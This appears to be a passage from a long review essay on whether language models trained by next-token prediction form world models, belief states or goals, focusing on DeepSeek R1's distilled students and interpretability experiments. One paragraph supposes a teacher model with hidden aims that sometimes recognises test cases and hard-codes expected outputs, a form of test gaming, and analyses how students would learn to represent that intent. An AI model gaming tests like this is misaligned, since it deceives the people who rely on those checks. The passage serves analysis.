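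*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the theorem's scope. Richens and colleagues had observed that even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model, provided its failure rate stays bounded for long enough sequences of subgoals. Lu and colleagues prove that imperfect agents can't meet this condition at every length, at least if they act deterministically on the current state and goal. For any bound below 100%, such an agent's failure rate exceeds it on some longer goal. For example, an agent that is 99% as good as possible at each of 500 independent subgoals completes the whole sequence less than 1% as often as a perfect agent. The 2025 theorem still holds for any fixed length at which the agent stays within the bound.

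Lu and colleagues offer separate guarantees for the transitions that an agent handles well, instead of one guarantee for the whole environment. In one of their examples, this reduces the maximum error for goals of length 100 from 5.31% to 0.67%. To confirm that the agent qualifies, they need to measure the true transition probability independently. Without this check, behaviour can be misleading, because if an agent performs badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as good. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem with goals. An observer who doesn't know how competent an agent is can attribute its failures to poor planning, unusual goals or mistaken beliefs about the world.

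Language models usually sample their tokens from a distribution, but the 2025 theorem doesn't cover random policies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies with a failure rate below one half, and to environments that the agent only partly observes. The limit makes sense because an agent that chose between two complementary bets by tossing a coin would win half the time without knowing anything about the environment.

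The theorems' conditions concern only the policy, so they apply equally to a general agent and a perfect copy of it. A student that matched such a teacher everywhere would contain the same information about the environment, even though it was trained only to predict. But if the student only writes mathematics and the state is the text so far, the effect of each action is certain, and the model one could extract would record only that writing a token adds it to the text. The 2025 theorem also requires that the agent be able to return to earlier states, which is impossible when text only grows. The theorems are more informative about students that operate software or other tools, whose actions have uncertain effects that they can often undo.

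### What R1's students need to represent

These results suggest what the next-token loss should encourage in DeepSeek's student models. The argument below is derived from how DeepSeek trained the models, not from experiments.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, correctness was part of the reward throughout R1's reasoning training. DeepSeek then kept only the reasoning traces with correct answers, so the author is trying to get the answer right in nearly all of the students' training text. A student therefore learns to reason mostly from one author with one overriding desire, rather than from the population of authors with different desires that Andreas describes.

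This is then a case of a fixed goal. A variable for whether the author wants a correct answer would hardly improve the student's predictions, so training puts little pressure on the student to form one. The student can instead build the goal into its general methods for choosing the next step, as the single-purpose route-finder does with its destination. The exceptions are usually clear from the prompt. General samples such as writing tasks often call for something other than a correct answer, and the intended language differs between problems.

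Subgoals are different because they change within a trace and often aren't stated in the text. When the teacher writes "Wait" after finding that n² = 144, it may be about to recheck the formula for the minimum or to consider the factorisation 17 × 17. The words that follow depend on which it is. If the two subgoals are equally likely at first, and each new phrase fits the teacher's actual subgoal with probability 0.9, the numbers are the same as for the agent on the line. After one phrase about the formula, the best estimate of the probability that the next phrase is also about it rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

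The teacher can also switch subgoals, so the student must allow for this. If the teacher has a 5% chance of changing its subgoal before each phrase, the best prediction is 0.79 instead of 0.82 after one phrase about the formula, and 0.85 instead of 0.89 after two. A student that predicts well should therefore keep updating its estimate of what the teacher is doing, such as checking a step, trying another method or finishing the answer.

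If this is right, failing to find a variable for correctness in a student would not be evidence that it isn't a predictor, since a predictor of these traces doesn't need one. The failure would be harder to interpret for those who think a student's internal computation determines whether it is a predictor or an agent. They would look for a goal that an experimenter can change to redirect the student's choices, but a student could plan towards correct answers without storing that goal anywhere in particular. Finding a variable for the current subgoal wouldn't settle the question either, because a predictor of the teacher and a reasoner using the teacher's methods would both need to track it.

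The derivation shows what the loss rewards, which may differ from what the students contain. They were first trained on text by many authors with different aims, so they may already have had variables for an author's goals. Distillation on reasoning problems put little pressure on them to keep updating such a variable or to erase it, so a short period of training could leave it fixed at the value for a careful solver. General methods also describe hundreds of thousands of traces on varied problems much more compactly than a table of memorised steps. Those methods might include a planner with a separately stored goal, but a collection of good habits could work as well, especially since the teacher writes out so much of its search.

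The conclusion would also change if the teacher had hidden aims that varied. Suppose 10% of its programming solutions recognised the test cases and returned the expected outputs, while the rest solved the problem properly. Both kinds of solution would pass DeepSeek's tests, so both could end up in the training data. The early reasoning in a trace would often contain hints about which kind was coming, and a student that used these hints would predict the code better. The loss would then reward the student for representing whether the teacher intended to cheat.

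## What networks trained to predict agents represent

Only experiments can show whether real networks track the hidden variables that would lower their loss. The clearest experiments use very small networks and artificial sources of text. In these settings, an experimenter can calculate the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to the hidden variables after every token and compare them with the network's activations.

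### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, reported the first result of this kind. One of their sources, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two. It then emits its new state's token with probability 0.85, and otherwise one of the other tokens. A reader who knows these rules starts by giving each state a probability of one third. After an A, the reader gives the first state 0.85. If a B follows, this falls to 0.36 and the second state's probability rises to 0.59.

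Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The points for all possible token sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict tokens from this source without giving it any information about the states. They fitted a linear readout from the 64 activations in its final layer to the three ideal probabilities, and the readout reproduced the fractal.

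A flexible enough readout can produce patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran several checks. A readout fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the readout mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, becoming more accurate as the loss fell.

Another source repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor needs it for the third. A network that kept only what mattered for the next token would lose the first bit, but the trained network kept this kind of information. Distances between its representations of different belief states matched the ideal distances with an R² of 0.95, where R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains.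 Differences in next-token predictions explained much less, with an R² of 0.31. Shai and colleagues had to combine activations from all layers to find these belief states, because no single layer contained them all.

Next-token training can produce something close to the belief states that computational mechanics describes. However, Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these states, and their sources had only three to five hidden states. An ideal belief state for ordinary language would have far more dimensions than a network has activations, so a language model could hold only a compressed version. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that perfectly predicts the source with the three-bit pattern but does not represent its belief states linearly, so a linear readout could miss a belief state that a network computes.

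Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer computes its beliefs about Mess3. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all earlier tokens at once. They found that attention approximates the belief about the hidden state S at position d by adding a separate correction for each token z seen so far:

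$$P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s) - P(S_d)\big]$$

The correction for a token n places back shrinks in proportion to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. In a noisier version of Mess3, where x = 0.15 and each state emits its matching token 60% of the time, the sum gives the three states probabilities of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.13 after an A and then a B. The exact values are 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, adjusts these approximate probabilities to nearly exact ones.

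The formula also led to the prediction that a network needs more than one attention head (one unit of the attention mechanism) when x is above one third. In that case 1 − 3x is negative, so the correction for a token changes sign with each step back. A single head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. A network with one head did represent the beliefs incompletely and predict worse, and adding a second head fixed both problems. This is better evidence about the computation than a readout alone, but only for one simple family of sources.

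### Separate beliefs about two automata

These sources did not interact with anything. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint output of two automata that respond to each other. When an automaton receives a symbol, it emits one of its own and updates its hidden memory according to a table of probabilities. Its output is the other's next input.

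In the main experiment, one automaton was a version of Mess3 with three hidden states, and the other had two hidden states. Mess3's behavior depended on the symbol it received. With one input, it kept its state 90% of the time and emitted the matching symbol 85% of the time, and with the other, these figures were 70% and 60%. The four-layer transformer trained on eight-token sequences, with each token containing one symbol from each automaton. Its final loss was within a few thousandths of a nat of the lowest possible.

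An observer who sees every symbol can keep a separate belief about each automaton. If their memories start out independent, they remain independent given the symbols exchanged:

$$P(r,\,u\mid \text{symbols so far}) = P(r\mid \text{symbols so far})\,P(u\mid \text{symbols so far})$$

where r is the memory of the first automaton and u is the memory of the second together with the symbol it is about to pass on. This holds because the update for each new pair of symbols is a product of one update for r and another for u. Here r has three possible values and u has four, so a single belief about all twelve combinations takes 11 numbers. Two separate beliefs take only 2 + 3 = 5.

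Linear readouts recovered both beliefs from the trained network's final layer, with an R² of at least 0.992 on sequences not used to fit them. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because readouts already reached at least 0.83 before training when Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the automata's roles. A random network's activations still carry information about the tokens it has received. But training reduced the readouts' error by a factor of 40 to 280, whereas readouts for beliefs from shuffled sequences never worked.

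To find out whether the network used these beliefs, the team changed them. They took the network's activations at the end of one sequence and replaced the part encoding one automaton's belief with the corresponding part from another sequence, leaving the other belief as it was. They could calculate what an ideal predictor with this mixed pair of beliefs would predict, and measured how much closer the edit brought the network to it:

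$$\text{gap closed} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{edited}}\,\|\,p_{\text{target}})}{D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{unedited}}\,\|\,p_{\text{target}})}$$

In the main experiment, the edits closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited network's prediction and the target. An edit would do this if it reduced the distance from 0.50 nats to 0.01 nats. When the researchers moved a belief only part of the way towards its replacement, the predictions also moved by about the right amount, which suggests that the network computes its predictions from the belief and hasn't just memorised a prediction for each sequence.

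Ehrlich and colleagues had to fit a map from beliefs to activations to make their edits, because reversing the readouts sometimes gave directions that reflected a belief but had little effect on predictions. Even the fitted map sometimes failed with a third type of automaton. In one loop containing it, edits closed 74% and 90% of the gap. With the roles swapped, they closed 69% for one automaton and −41% for the other, so the second edit moved the prediction further from its target. The researchers couldn't explain this failure.

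The more automata there are, the more numbers a network saves by keeping a separate belief about each one. In another experiment, up to five automata passed symbols around a ring, as in the game of telephone. A joint belief about all five would need 59,048 numbers, compared with 40 for five separate beliefs. With three or more automata, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in the network's activations was within one of the number expected for separate beliefs. With five, a joint belief would have needed about eleven times as many dimensions to account for most of the variation.

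Hiding one automaton's symbols removes this advantage, because the observer can no longer update the two beliefs separately. In a test with two five-state automata, representing the ideal beliefs took 8 dimensions when both sets of symbols were visible and about 22 when one was hidden. Networks trained on the text with hidden symbols also used more dimensions, even though that text contained less information. A student trained on traces that omit a tool's replies might have the same problem, since it would have to infer both what the tool returned and what the teacher was doing.

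### Factors without goals

These experiments don't show that networks represent the agents behind a text, in the sense of "agent" used here. Ehrlich and colleagues call their automata agents, but they use the word for anything that turns inputs into outputs. The automata follow fixed tables of probabilities and don't promote any outcome. Editing a belief about one of them changes what the network predicts it will do, but doesn't change a goal, because the automata have none.

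The paper also proves that any process producing two streams of symbols can be described as two automata in a feedback loop. The proof starts from an ordinary rule of probability. At each step, the chance of a pair of symbols x and y is

$$P(x_t,y_t\mid \text{past}) = P(y_t\mid \text{past})\;P(x_t\mid y_t,\text{past})$$

The first factor becomes the rule for an automaton that emits y, and the second becomes the rule for an automaton that receives y and emits x. Neither rule depends on future symbols, so each automaton can follow its rule as the process unfolds. Together they reproduce the original process exactly.

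Daily records of temperature and rainfall, for example, fit this description. One automaton produces each day's temperature from the record so far, and the other produces the rainfall from that record and the new temperature. If these automata needed only small memories, a network trained on the records might well keep a separate belief about each, and an experimenter could edit one without changing the other. That would reveal a compact way to divide up the data, but it wouldn't show that the weather has goals.

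The theorem doesn't guarantee that the division is useful, because the automata may need enormous memories. Finding separate beliefs in a network is still informative, since it shows that a compact division exists and that the network learned it. To show that a network represents a goal, an experiment would have to use a network trained on a source whose goals vary, and show that editing the network's belief about the goal redirects its predictions in every setting.

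Ehrlich and colleagues tested only small transformers and sources whose hidden states they knew. In a pretrained language model, the ideal beliefs are unknown, so researchers would first have to discover which beliefs to look for. Ehrlich and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Pereira and Zuidema in which models encoded an accurate picture of a puzzle but failed to maintain it through a reasoning trace. Restoring the earlier representation partly restored their performance. A belief found at the start of a reasoning model's trace may therefore have little influence by the end.

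### Predicting learners

A source that learns as it goes gives a predictor something else to track. In 2022, a DeepMind team published Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, which tested whether a network could pick up the learning itself. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each complete history, from the first clumsy attempts to nearly optimal play. They then trained a transformer to predict every action from the history before it, with the loss

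$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t\mid h_{t-1},o_t)$$

where h is the history of observations, actions and rewards, o is the current observation and a is the action the learner took. This is the next-token loss applied to actions. The transformer received no reward for doing well.

One of the tasks, Dark Room, takes place on a grid of 81 squares with a hidden goal. In each 20-step episode, the player observes its position and gets a reward whenever it stands on the goal square. Laskin and colleagues gave the trained transformer new versions of the task and let it act, adding its attempts and rewards to its input. It explored, found the goal and returned to it more efficiently in later episodes, although its weights stayed fixed during these episodes. In a harder task with a hidden key and a hidden door, the transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible layouts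 and became nearly optimal on layouts that were mostly new to it.

A second transformer, trained the same way but only on experts' actions, failed to explore and improve in most tasks. The difference was especially clear when both models started with the history of a mediocre player. The expert-trained model continued at about that level, whereas the one trained on learning histories improved until it was close to optimal. The model trained on learning histories needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal method, because a shorter one would rarely show the learner getting better.

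The expert-trained model's failure resembles the example of the prize and the frog from Ortega and colleagues. An expert at one version of Dark Room walks straight to the goal because it learned the goal's location in earlier training. A model that copies the expert lacks this information, and the expert data contain few examples of recovering from a failed search. A learner at the start of its history also lacks this information, so its actions show how to search and how to use the rewards it finds.

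These results are strong evidence that a network trained only to predict can respond to the consequences of its actions. They don't show that the transformer has a goal of its own, because it may be predicting what a learner would do after this history of successes and failures, which in these tasks means improving. Laskin and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for a representation of the hidden goal. But a good predictor in Dark Room has to use something equivalent to the goal's location, because that location differs between tasks and can be inferred only from the rewards.

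DeepSeek's data are closer to the expert demonstrations, because the students trained on separate solutions from one checkpoint, with no rewards in the text. The traces show the teacher correcting itself within a problem, but not improving from one problem to the next as it learns which answers were right, so the students had no comparable reason to learn to improve across problems.

### Chess networks and look-ahead

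Chess has a fixed goal, but its positions rarely repeat. Shai and colleagues point out that if the position on the board determines the distribution of future moves, the belief state of an ideal predictor corresponds to that position. Such a predictor must track the board, but it doesn't need a variable for whether the players want to win.

Predicting good chess moves may still require working out their consequences. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained networks to estimate in one pass the evaluations that a chess engine had calculated by searching through many lines of play. The networks played strongly without an explicit search. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence that another network, Leela Chess Zero, represents likely later moves when it chooses the current one.

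Leela learned through self-play, so this finding doesn't show that a network trained on an engine's evaluations looks ahead in the same way. Evidence of look-ahead also wouldn't show whether such a network is an agent, since predicting chess moves well may require looking ahead too.

Predicting which moves are likely to win is also separate from trying to win. Suppose a network gives three legal moves winning chances of 62%, 55% and 20%. A program that always plays the move with the highest number plays to win, but changing it to choose the lowest makes it play to lose, using the same network. A student trained on traces doesn't separate estimates from choices in this way, because its probabilities already favour whatever the teacher tended to write.

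### Short programs as an alternative to goals

A predictor can also do well without inferring goals at all. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, start from the observation that much everyday behaviour follows routines. To predict that a pedestrian will cross when the light turns green, nobody needs to know where the pedestrian is going. Their method, called ROTE, asks a language model to write short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour seen so far. It then weights each program λ by

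$$P(\lambda\mid \text{history}) \propto P(\lambda)\prod_i P(a_i\mid o_i,\lambda)$$

where P(λ) is the program's prior probability, o is what the agent observed and a is what it did. Each program predicts one action, and a small probability ε covers all the others. With six possible actions and ε set to 0.1, a correct prediction gets a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02. One extra mistake therefore reduces a program's weight by a factor of 45.

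Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with AutoToM, which does infer goals. AutoToM uses a language model to suggest what an agent might believe and want, then calculates which action best fits. They also compared ROTE with a network trained to copy actions and a language model asked directly for the next action. In a grid world where agents move coloured blocks, ROTE predicted both scripted agents and people significantly better than all three. It predicted people about as accurately as human observers did. When the researchers moved a scripted agent to a new grid, the programs ROTE had inferred from the old grid still predicted the agent better than the other methods did.

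ROTE had an advantage in the grid world because Jha and colleagues had written the scripts as programs and asked the human players to act out the same ten scripts. Human observers still beat ROTE on some tasks there, including one in which the player had to move all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE also did best in a household simulator where language models carried out chores, although it had to predict only which of 19 high-level tools an agent would use next. In the simulator, forcing the programs into a rigid sequence of states made predictions significantly worse. Jha and colleagues suggest that goal inference may suit such settings better.

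A program can include a goal. One of the hand-written scripts finds green blocks with a standard path-finding algorithm, so it has a target and a planner, while a program that patrols in a circle has neither. ROTE can represent both kinds of behaviour and doesn't have to explain a habit as the pursuit of some unlikely goal. However, it uses a language model to write explicit programs, so its success shows that such programs are enough for good predictions but doesn't show what a network learns from next-token training.

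Predicting a reasoning trace probably takes a mixture of the two. A routine such as rechecking a result that looks too simple could predict when the teacher writes "Wait", much as the crosswalk routine predicts a pedestrian. It wouldn't predict which substitution the teacher tries next on an unfamiliar problem, because that depends on what the problem asks for. A student that learned only such routines would sound like its teacher but often fail at those steps.

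## How much of the teacher's reasoning the student acquires

DeepSeek's students solve far more problems than the models they started from, so they must have learned more from the teacher's traces than a habit of writing "Wait". They may have learned only when to use methods they already had, in which case their reasoning comes mainly from their earlier training. If they learned new methods, they also acquired some of what reinforcement learning produced in the teacher.

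### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models reason without changing their weights. They studied nine pairs, each with a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. Four of the reasoning models were DeepSeek's students. Four belonged to the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models. The ninth, QwQ-32B, went through supervised training on reasoning text and then reinforcement learning.

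Venhoff and colleagues first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into categories. They had the model answer about 12,000 exam questions and averaged its activations over each of some 430,000 sentences. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few recurring patterns, and settled on 5 to 15 patterns per model. Finally, they had another language model name each pattern based on the sentences that best matched it. The names included "step-by-step planning" and "answer declaration".

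Next, they trained a steering vector for each category. This is a list of numbers that, when added to a network's activations, changes what it writes. The researchers ran the base model over the reasoning model's traces and found the tokens where its top prediction differed from what the reasoning model had written. At each of these points, they changed the base model's activations h, a little over a third of the way through its layers, to

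$$h' = h + \alpha(h,c)\,v_c$$

where c is the category, v_c is its vector and α is a strength chosen by a small auxiliary network. Training adjusted the vectors and the auxiliary network to make the reasoning model's token more probable.

The last step combined the two models into a hybrid that writes one token at a time. When both models rank the same token highest, the hybrid writes it. When they differ, the reasoning model's activations determine which category is used to steer the base model, and the hybrid writes the steered base model's top token. The reasoning model therefore determines when to intervene and which category to use, but the base model supplies the token.

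One task was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, got this wrong. When steered at about 12% of tokens using ORZ-32B's categories, it first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which give the correct answer, 17.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage the hybrid recovered:

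$$\text{gain recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid score} - \text{base score}}{\text{reasoning model's score} - \text{base score}}$$

The table gives scores on MATH-500 in percent. The last column averages the gain recovered over three sets of problems: MATH-500, school-level word problems, and 1,000 further competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Average gain recovered |
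|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% |
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81% |
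| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20% |

The average is about 76% for the ORZ models. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distilled models, but the average is 11% only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. Without it, the four students average about 8%. The fairest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where ORZ-32B and DeepSeek's student started from the same base model and reached similar scores. Steering with ORZ-32B's vectors added 20.7 points on MATH-500, while steering with the student's added 5.4.

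Venhoff and colleagues infer from this that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds or changes mechanisms. This agrees with the view of reinforcement learning as reweighting, which makes some of the base model's existing solutions more likely. Distillation instead trains the student on text from a different and much larger model, which may use methods the student lacks. Recovery was higher for the larger students, and the researchers suggest this is because larger base models already have more of these methods.

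### Whether the vectors missed the change

High recovery shows that a base model has the abilities it needs, since steering brought them out. Low recovery is harder to interpret because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, a handful of vectors may fail to bring out abilities that are there. In their control experiments, choosing categories at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and random vectors made the base model worse. But these controls used only ORZ models, so they can't show why the vectors did so little for the students.

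One possible reason is that a student's vectors have to give the base model an unfamiliar style as well as better reasoning. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained their own student from Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers and counted the words it used. "Wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" were common in the student's text and in R1's, but rare in text from the base model and from models trained from it by reinforcement learning. In the 14B pair, 82% of the steered tokens on MATH-500 fell under "problem restatement" and 17% under "metacognitive markers", and neither kind seems likely to improve the algebra.

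A limit of 2,048 tokens on the traces and answers is a less likely cause. Hu and colleagues found that answers on MATH-500 averaged 4,239 tokens for their student and 4,230 for ORZ-32B, so the limit should affect both kinds of model about equally at this size. Some of the students' scores also look surprisingly high compared with the 94.3% that DeepSeek reported for the 32B student on MATH-500. But using DeepSeek's score would raise the recovery there only from 15% to 16%.

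The results are therefore good evidence that DeepSeek's 32B student differs from its base model in ways that ORZ-32B does not, but weaker evidence that the difference lies in its reasoning mechanisms. A cleaner test would be to train Qwen2.5-32B on ORZ-32B's traces. If the resulting student's hybrid recovered as much as ORZ-32B's, the low figures for DeepSeek's students would come from the content or style of R1's traces, not from training by prediction.

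If distillation adds mechanisms, this counts against the simplest form of the persona account, in which training only selects a character that the base model could already simulate. The broader predictor view can accommodate it, since the next-token loss favors any mechanism that helps predict the traces. The result has little bearing on the view that equal policies make equal agents, because it compares the student with its starting model, not its teacher. It is most useful to the view that internal computation determines whether a model is a predictor or an agent, because two models with the same origin and similar scores seem to work differently inside. However, the difference doesn't separate predictors from agents, since QwQ-32B, whose training ended with rewards, gave results like those of the student, which never received any.

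### Features for self-checking

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for new mechanisms more directly in three of DeepSeek's Qwen students, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models' activations with one list of features. They trained it on R1 traces and general text, then compared how strongly each of its 32,768 features contributes to each model:

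$$s = \frac{\lVert d_{\text{student}}\rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{student}}\rVert + \lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert}$$

Here d is the vector that a feature adds to a model's activations, and the bars denote its size. A shared feature has a value near 0.5, and one found only in the student has a value near 1.

Most features were shared. Those most specific to the students included one for doubting an earlier step, which often appeared next to the word "wait", and one for checking a calculation. The 14B student had the most distinctive features on average. This fits poorly with Venhoff and colleagues' suggestion that larger base models already have more of what the traces teach. However, a larger student could both start with more of the teacher's methods and learn more new ones.

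When Baek and Tegmark switched off reasoning features that were stronger in the student, the student became much less likely to write words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The base model hardly changed, partly because of how they chose the features. Their other result is more telling: strengthening the base model's own features for such words didn't make it correct itself more. But a failure to steer is ambiguous here in the same way as in the hybrid experiment.

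Steering the students themselves works well. Strengthening one feature made a student repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5 − 1?" Earlier, in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had found similar controls in three students. They asked GPT-4o to label the sentences in which a student backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations in those sentences and subtracted the overall average. Adding the resulting vector on new tasks made the behaviour more common, and subtracting the vector made the behaviour rarer.

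These vectors are roughly what a student needs to track the teacher's current subgoal, but it would have to do that whether it was predicting the teacher or reasoning with the teacher's methods. Neither study tested for a goal, such as a variable that would make the student aim for a wrong answer. They changed how the student works on a problem, not what it is trying to find. If internal computation determines whether the student is an agent, there isn't yet enough evidence to call it one.

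### How little data is enough

If distillation mostly brings out abilities the student already has, a small number of traces should be enough. Hu and colleagues tested this with all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They had R1 answer each problem once and kept every answer, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. Training Qwen2.5-32B on this set, which has about a thousandth as many samples as DeepSeek's, raised its score on AIME 2024 from 16.8% to 61.2%. Other teams had used reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems to train three models from the same base model, and these scored between 27.3% and 50.6%. Training on just 100 of the 920 answers, chosen at random, was enough for a clear improvement.

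A hundred solutions can hardly teach much new mathematics. The base model could already solve 46.9% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in eight attempts. But on problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament of February 2025, held after the base model's release, it solved only 10.0% in eight attempts, whereas the student solved 34.6% in one. The base model's attempts at these problems averaged about 1,000 tokens and the student's more than 16,000. The traces may have taught the student to keep working for far longer, so that it could combine steps it could already do separately.

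Copying R1's vocabulary explains only part of the student's improvement. When Hu and colleagues stopped the student from writing words such as "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "but", its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, still about three times the base model's. Its MATH-500 score fell only from 93.8% to 91.7%. Some of the loss may occur because writing without such common words is awkward, and the student could still change its approach without using them.

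These findings may be compatible with the claim that distillation installs new mechanisms, though they seem to conflict with it. A base model could have all the necessary parts but need many small, coordinated weight changes to use them together, and a few fixed vectors couldn't imitate those changes. Venhoff and colleagues cite some evidence for this from Ward, Riechers and Shai, who in 2025 recovered 73–90% of reasoning performance with rank-1 adapters. Each adapter adjusts one of the network's weight matrices using just two vectors, but it affects the computation at every token.

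The result with 920 traces fits the persona account better than the hybrid experiment does. A base model that has read many careful solutions can already simulate a careful solver, and a few hundred traces may be enough to make that its default. The result is less helpful to the argument from equal policies, because so few solutions can't determine what R1 would do in most situations. Wherever the student behaves well outside them, it must be relying heavily on its base model. For those who look to internal computation, the result suggests that much of the student's computation was already in place before distillation. If the student does have a goal of its own, that goal could have come from training on human text.

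### More ways of solving a problem

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, found signs that students also gain solutions their starting models rarely produce. They sampled 256 solutions per contest problem from DeepSeek's 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students, from the students' starting models, and from models trained from these by reinforcement learning. They grouped solutions with similar wording and counted the groups. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct solutions, both right and wrong. Distillation increased the number of distinct correct solutions, but many wrong ones remained.

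Matsutani and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches new strategies, but their measure can't quite show this. It compares sequences of characters, so two solutions that use the same method can land in different groups if one is wordier. A student that solves more problems also has more correct samples to divide into groups. For example, if the starting model gets 26 of 256 attempts right and the student gets 128, the student's solutions could form more groups even if it uses no new strategies. The larger number of correct samples can't be the whole explanation, though, since reinforcement learning also raises the share of correct solutions but leaves fewer groups.

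The same contrast appeared when the researchers sorted sentences into 2,000 types of step. In models trained by reinforcement learning, a few types accounted for more of the text than in the starting models, and frequency fell about 2.5 times as steeply from the most common type to the least. In the students, it fell about a third as steeply as in the starting models.

Training on next-token loss should produce this kind of spread, because a student that can't match its teacher exactly gets a lower loss by covering too many continuations than by covering too few. The larger variety of solutions may therefore come partly from the teacher's methods and partly from the student's uncertainty about them. This supports the predictor view's claim that the training objective affects the student's behaviour. But it doesn't show that the student lacks aims, since an agent unsure of the best method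 would also try several.

### Trace length and difficulty

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* that students copy the form of R1's reasoning without its function. Their study builds on a 2025 finding by de Varda and colleagues that reasoning models tend to write longer traces for problems that take people longer to solve.

Hu and colleagues gave 14 models problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgement. They then correlated the log of the number of tokens a model wrote for each problem with the log of people's response times.

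| Models | Correlation with human response times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek's six students | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The students are more accurate than the instruction-tuned models, but the length of their reasoning corresponds less closely to how hard humans find the problems. Hu and colleagues describe this as a fall below the students' own starting point, which is accurate only for the largest student, the one that started from an instruction-tuned Llama model. The other five started from base models that the study didn't test. The gap between the students and the instruction-tuned models could therefore reflect instruction tuning that most students never had, rather than something distillation erased.

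The sample is also small, with one teacher and six students that all trained on the same data. The reported p-value of 0.011 for the difference between students and instruction-tuned models is about what one gets by treating the 36 model-task combinations in each group as independent, which they aren't. One of the logic tasks has only 20 problems, so a measured correlation of 0.4 on it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.7.

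Length is also a rough measure of reasoning. Hu and colleagues counted only the tokens before the final answer for the students, but the whole response for the instruction-tuned models. They also collected only one response per problem. If half the variance in a student's response length were due to chance, such as happening to recheck some answers twice, a true correlation of 0.64 would be measured as 0.45 (0.64 × √0.5).

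Hu and colleagues also propose a "linear inflation law", under which a student writes about 2.44 times as much as its counterpart on any problem. They base this on average tokens per correct answer, which can't show what happens on individual problems. If the law held for every problem, it would contradict their main result. Multiplying every length by 2.44 adds 0.89 to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation with response times unchanged, so the students' correlation would be 0.53 instead of the observed 0.34. The students must therefore distribute their effort across problems differently from their counterparts.

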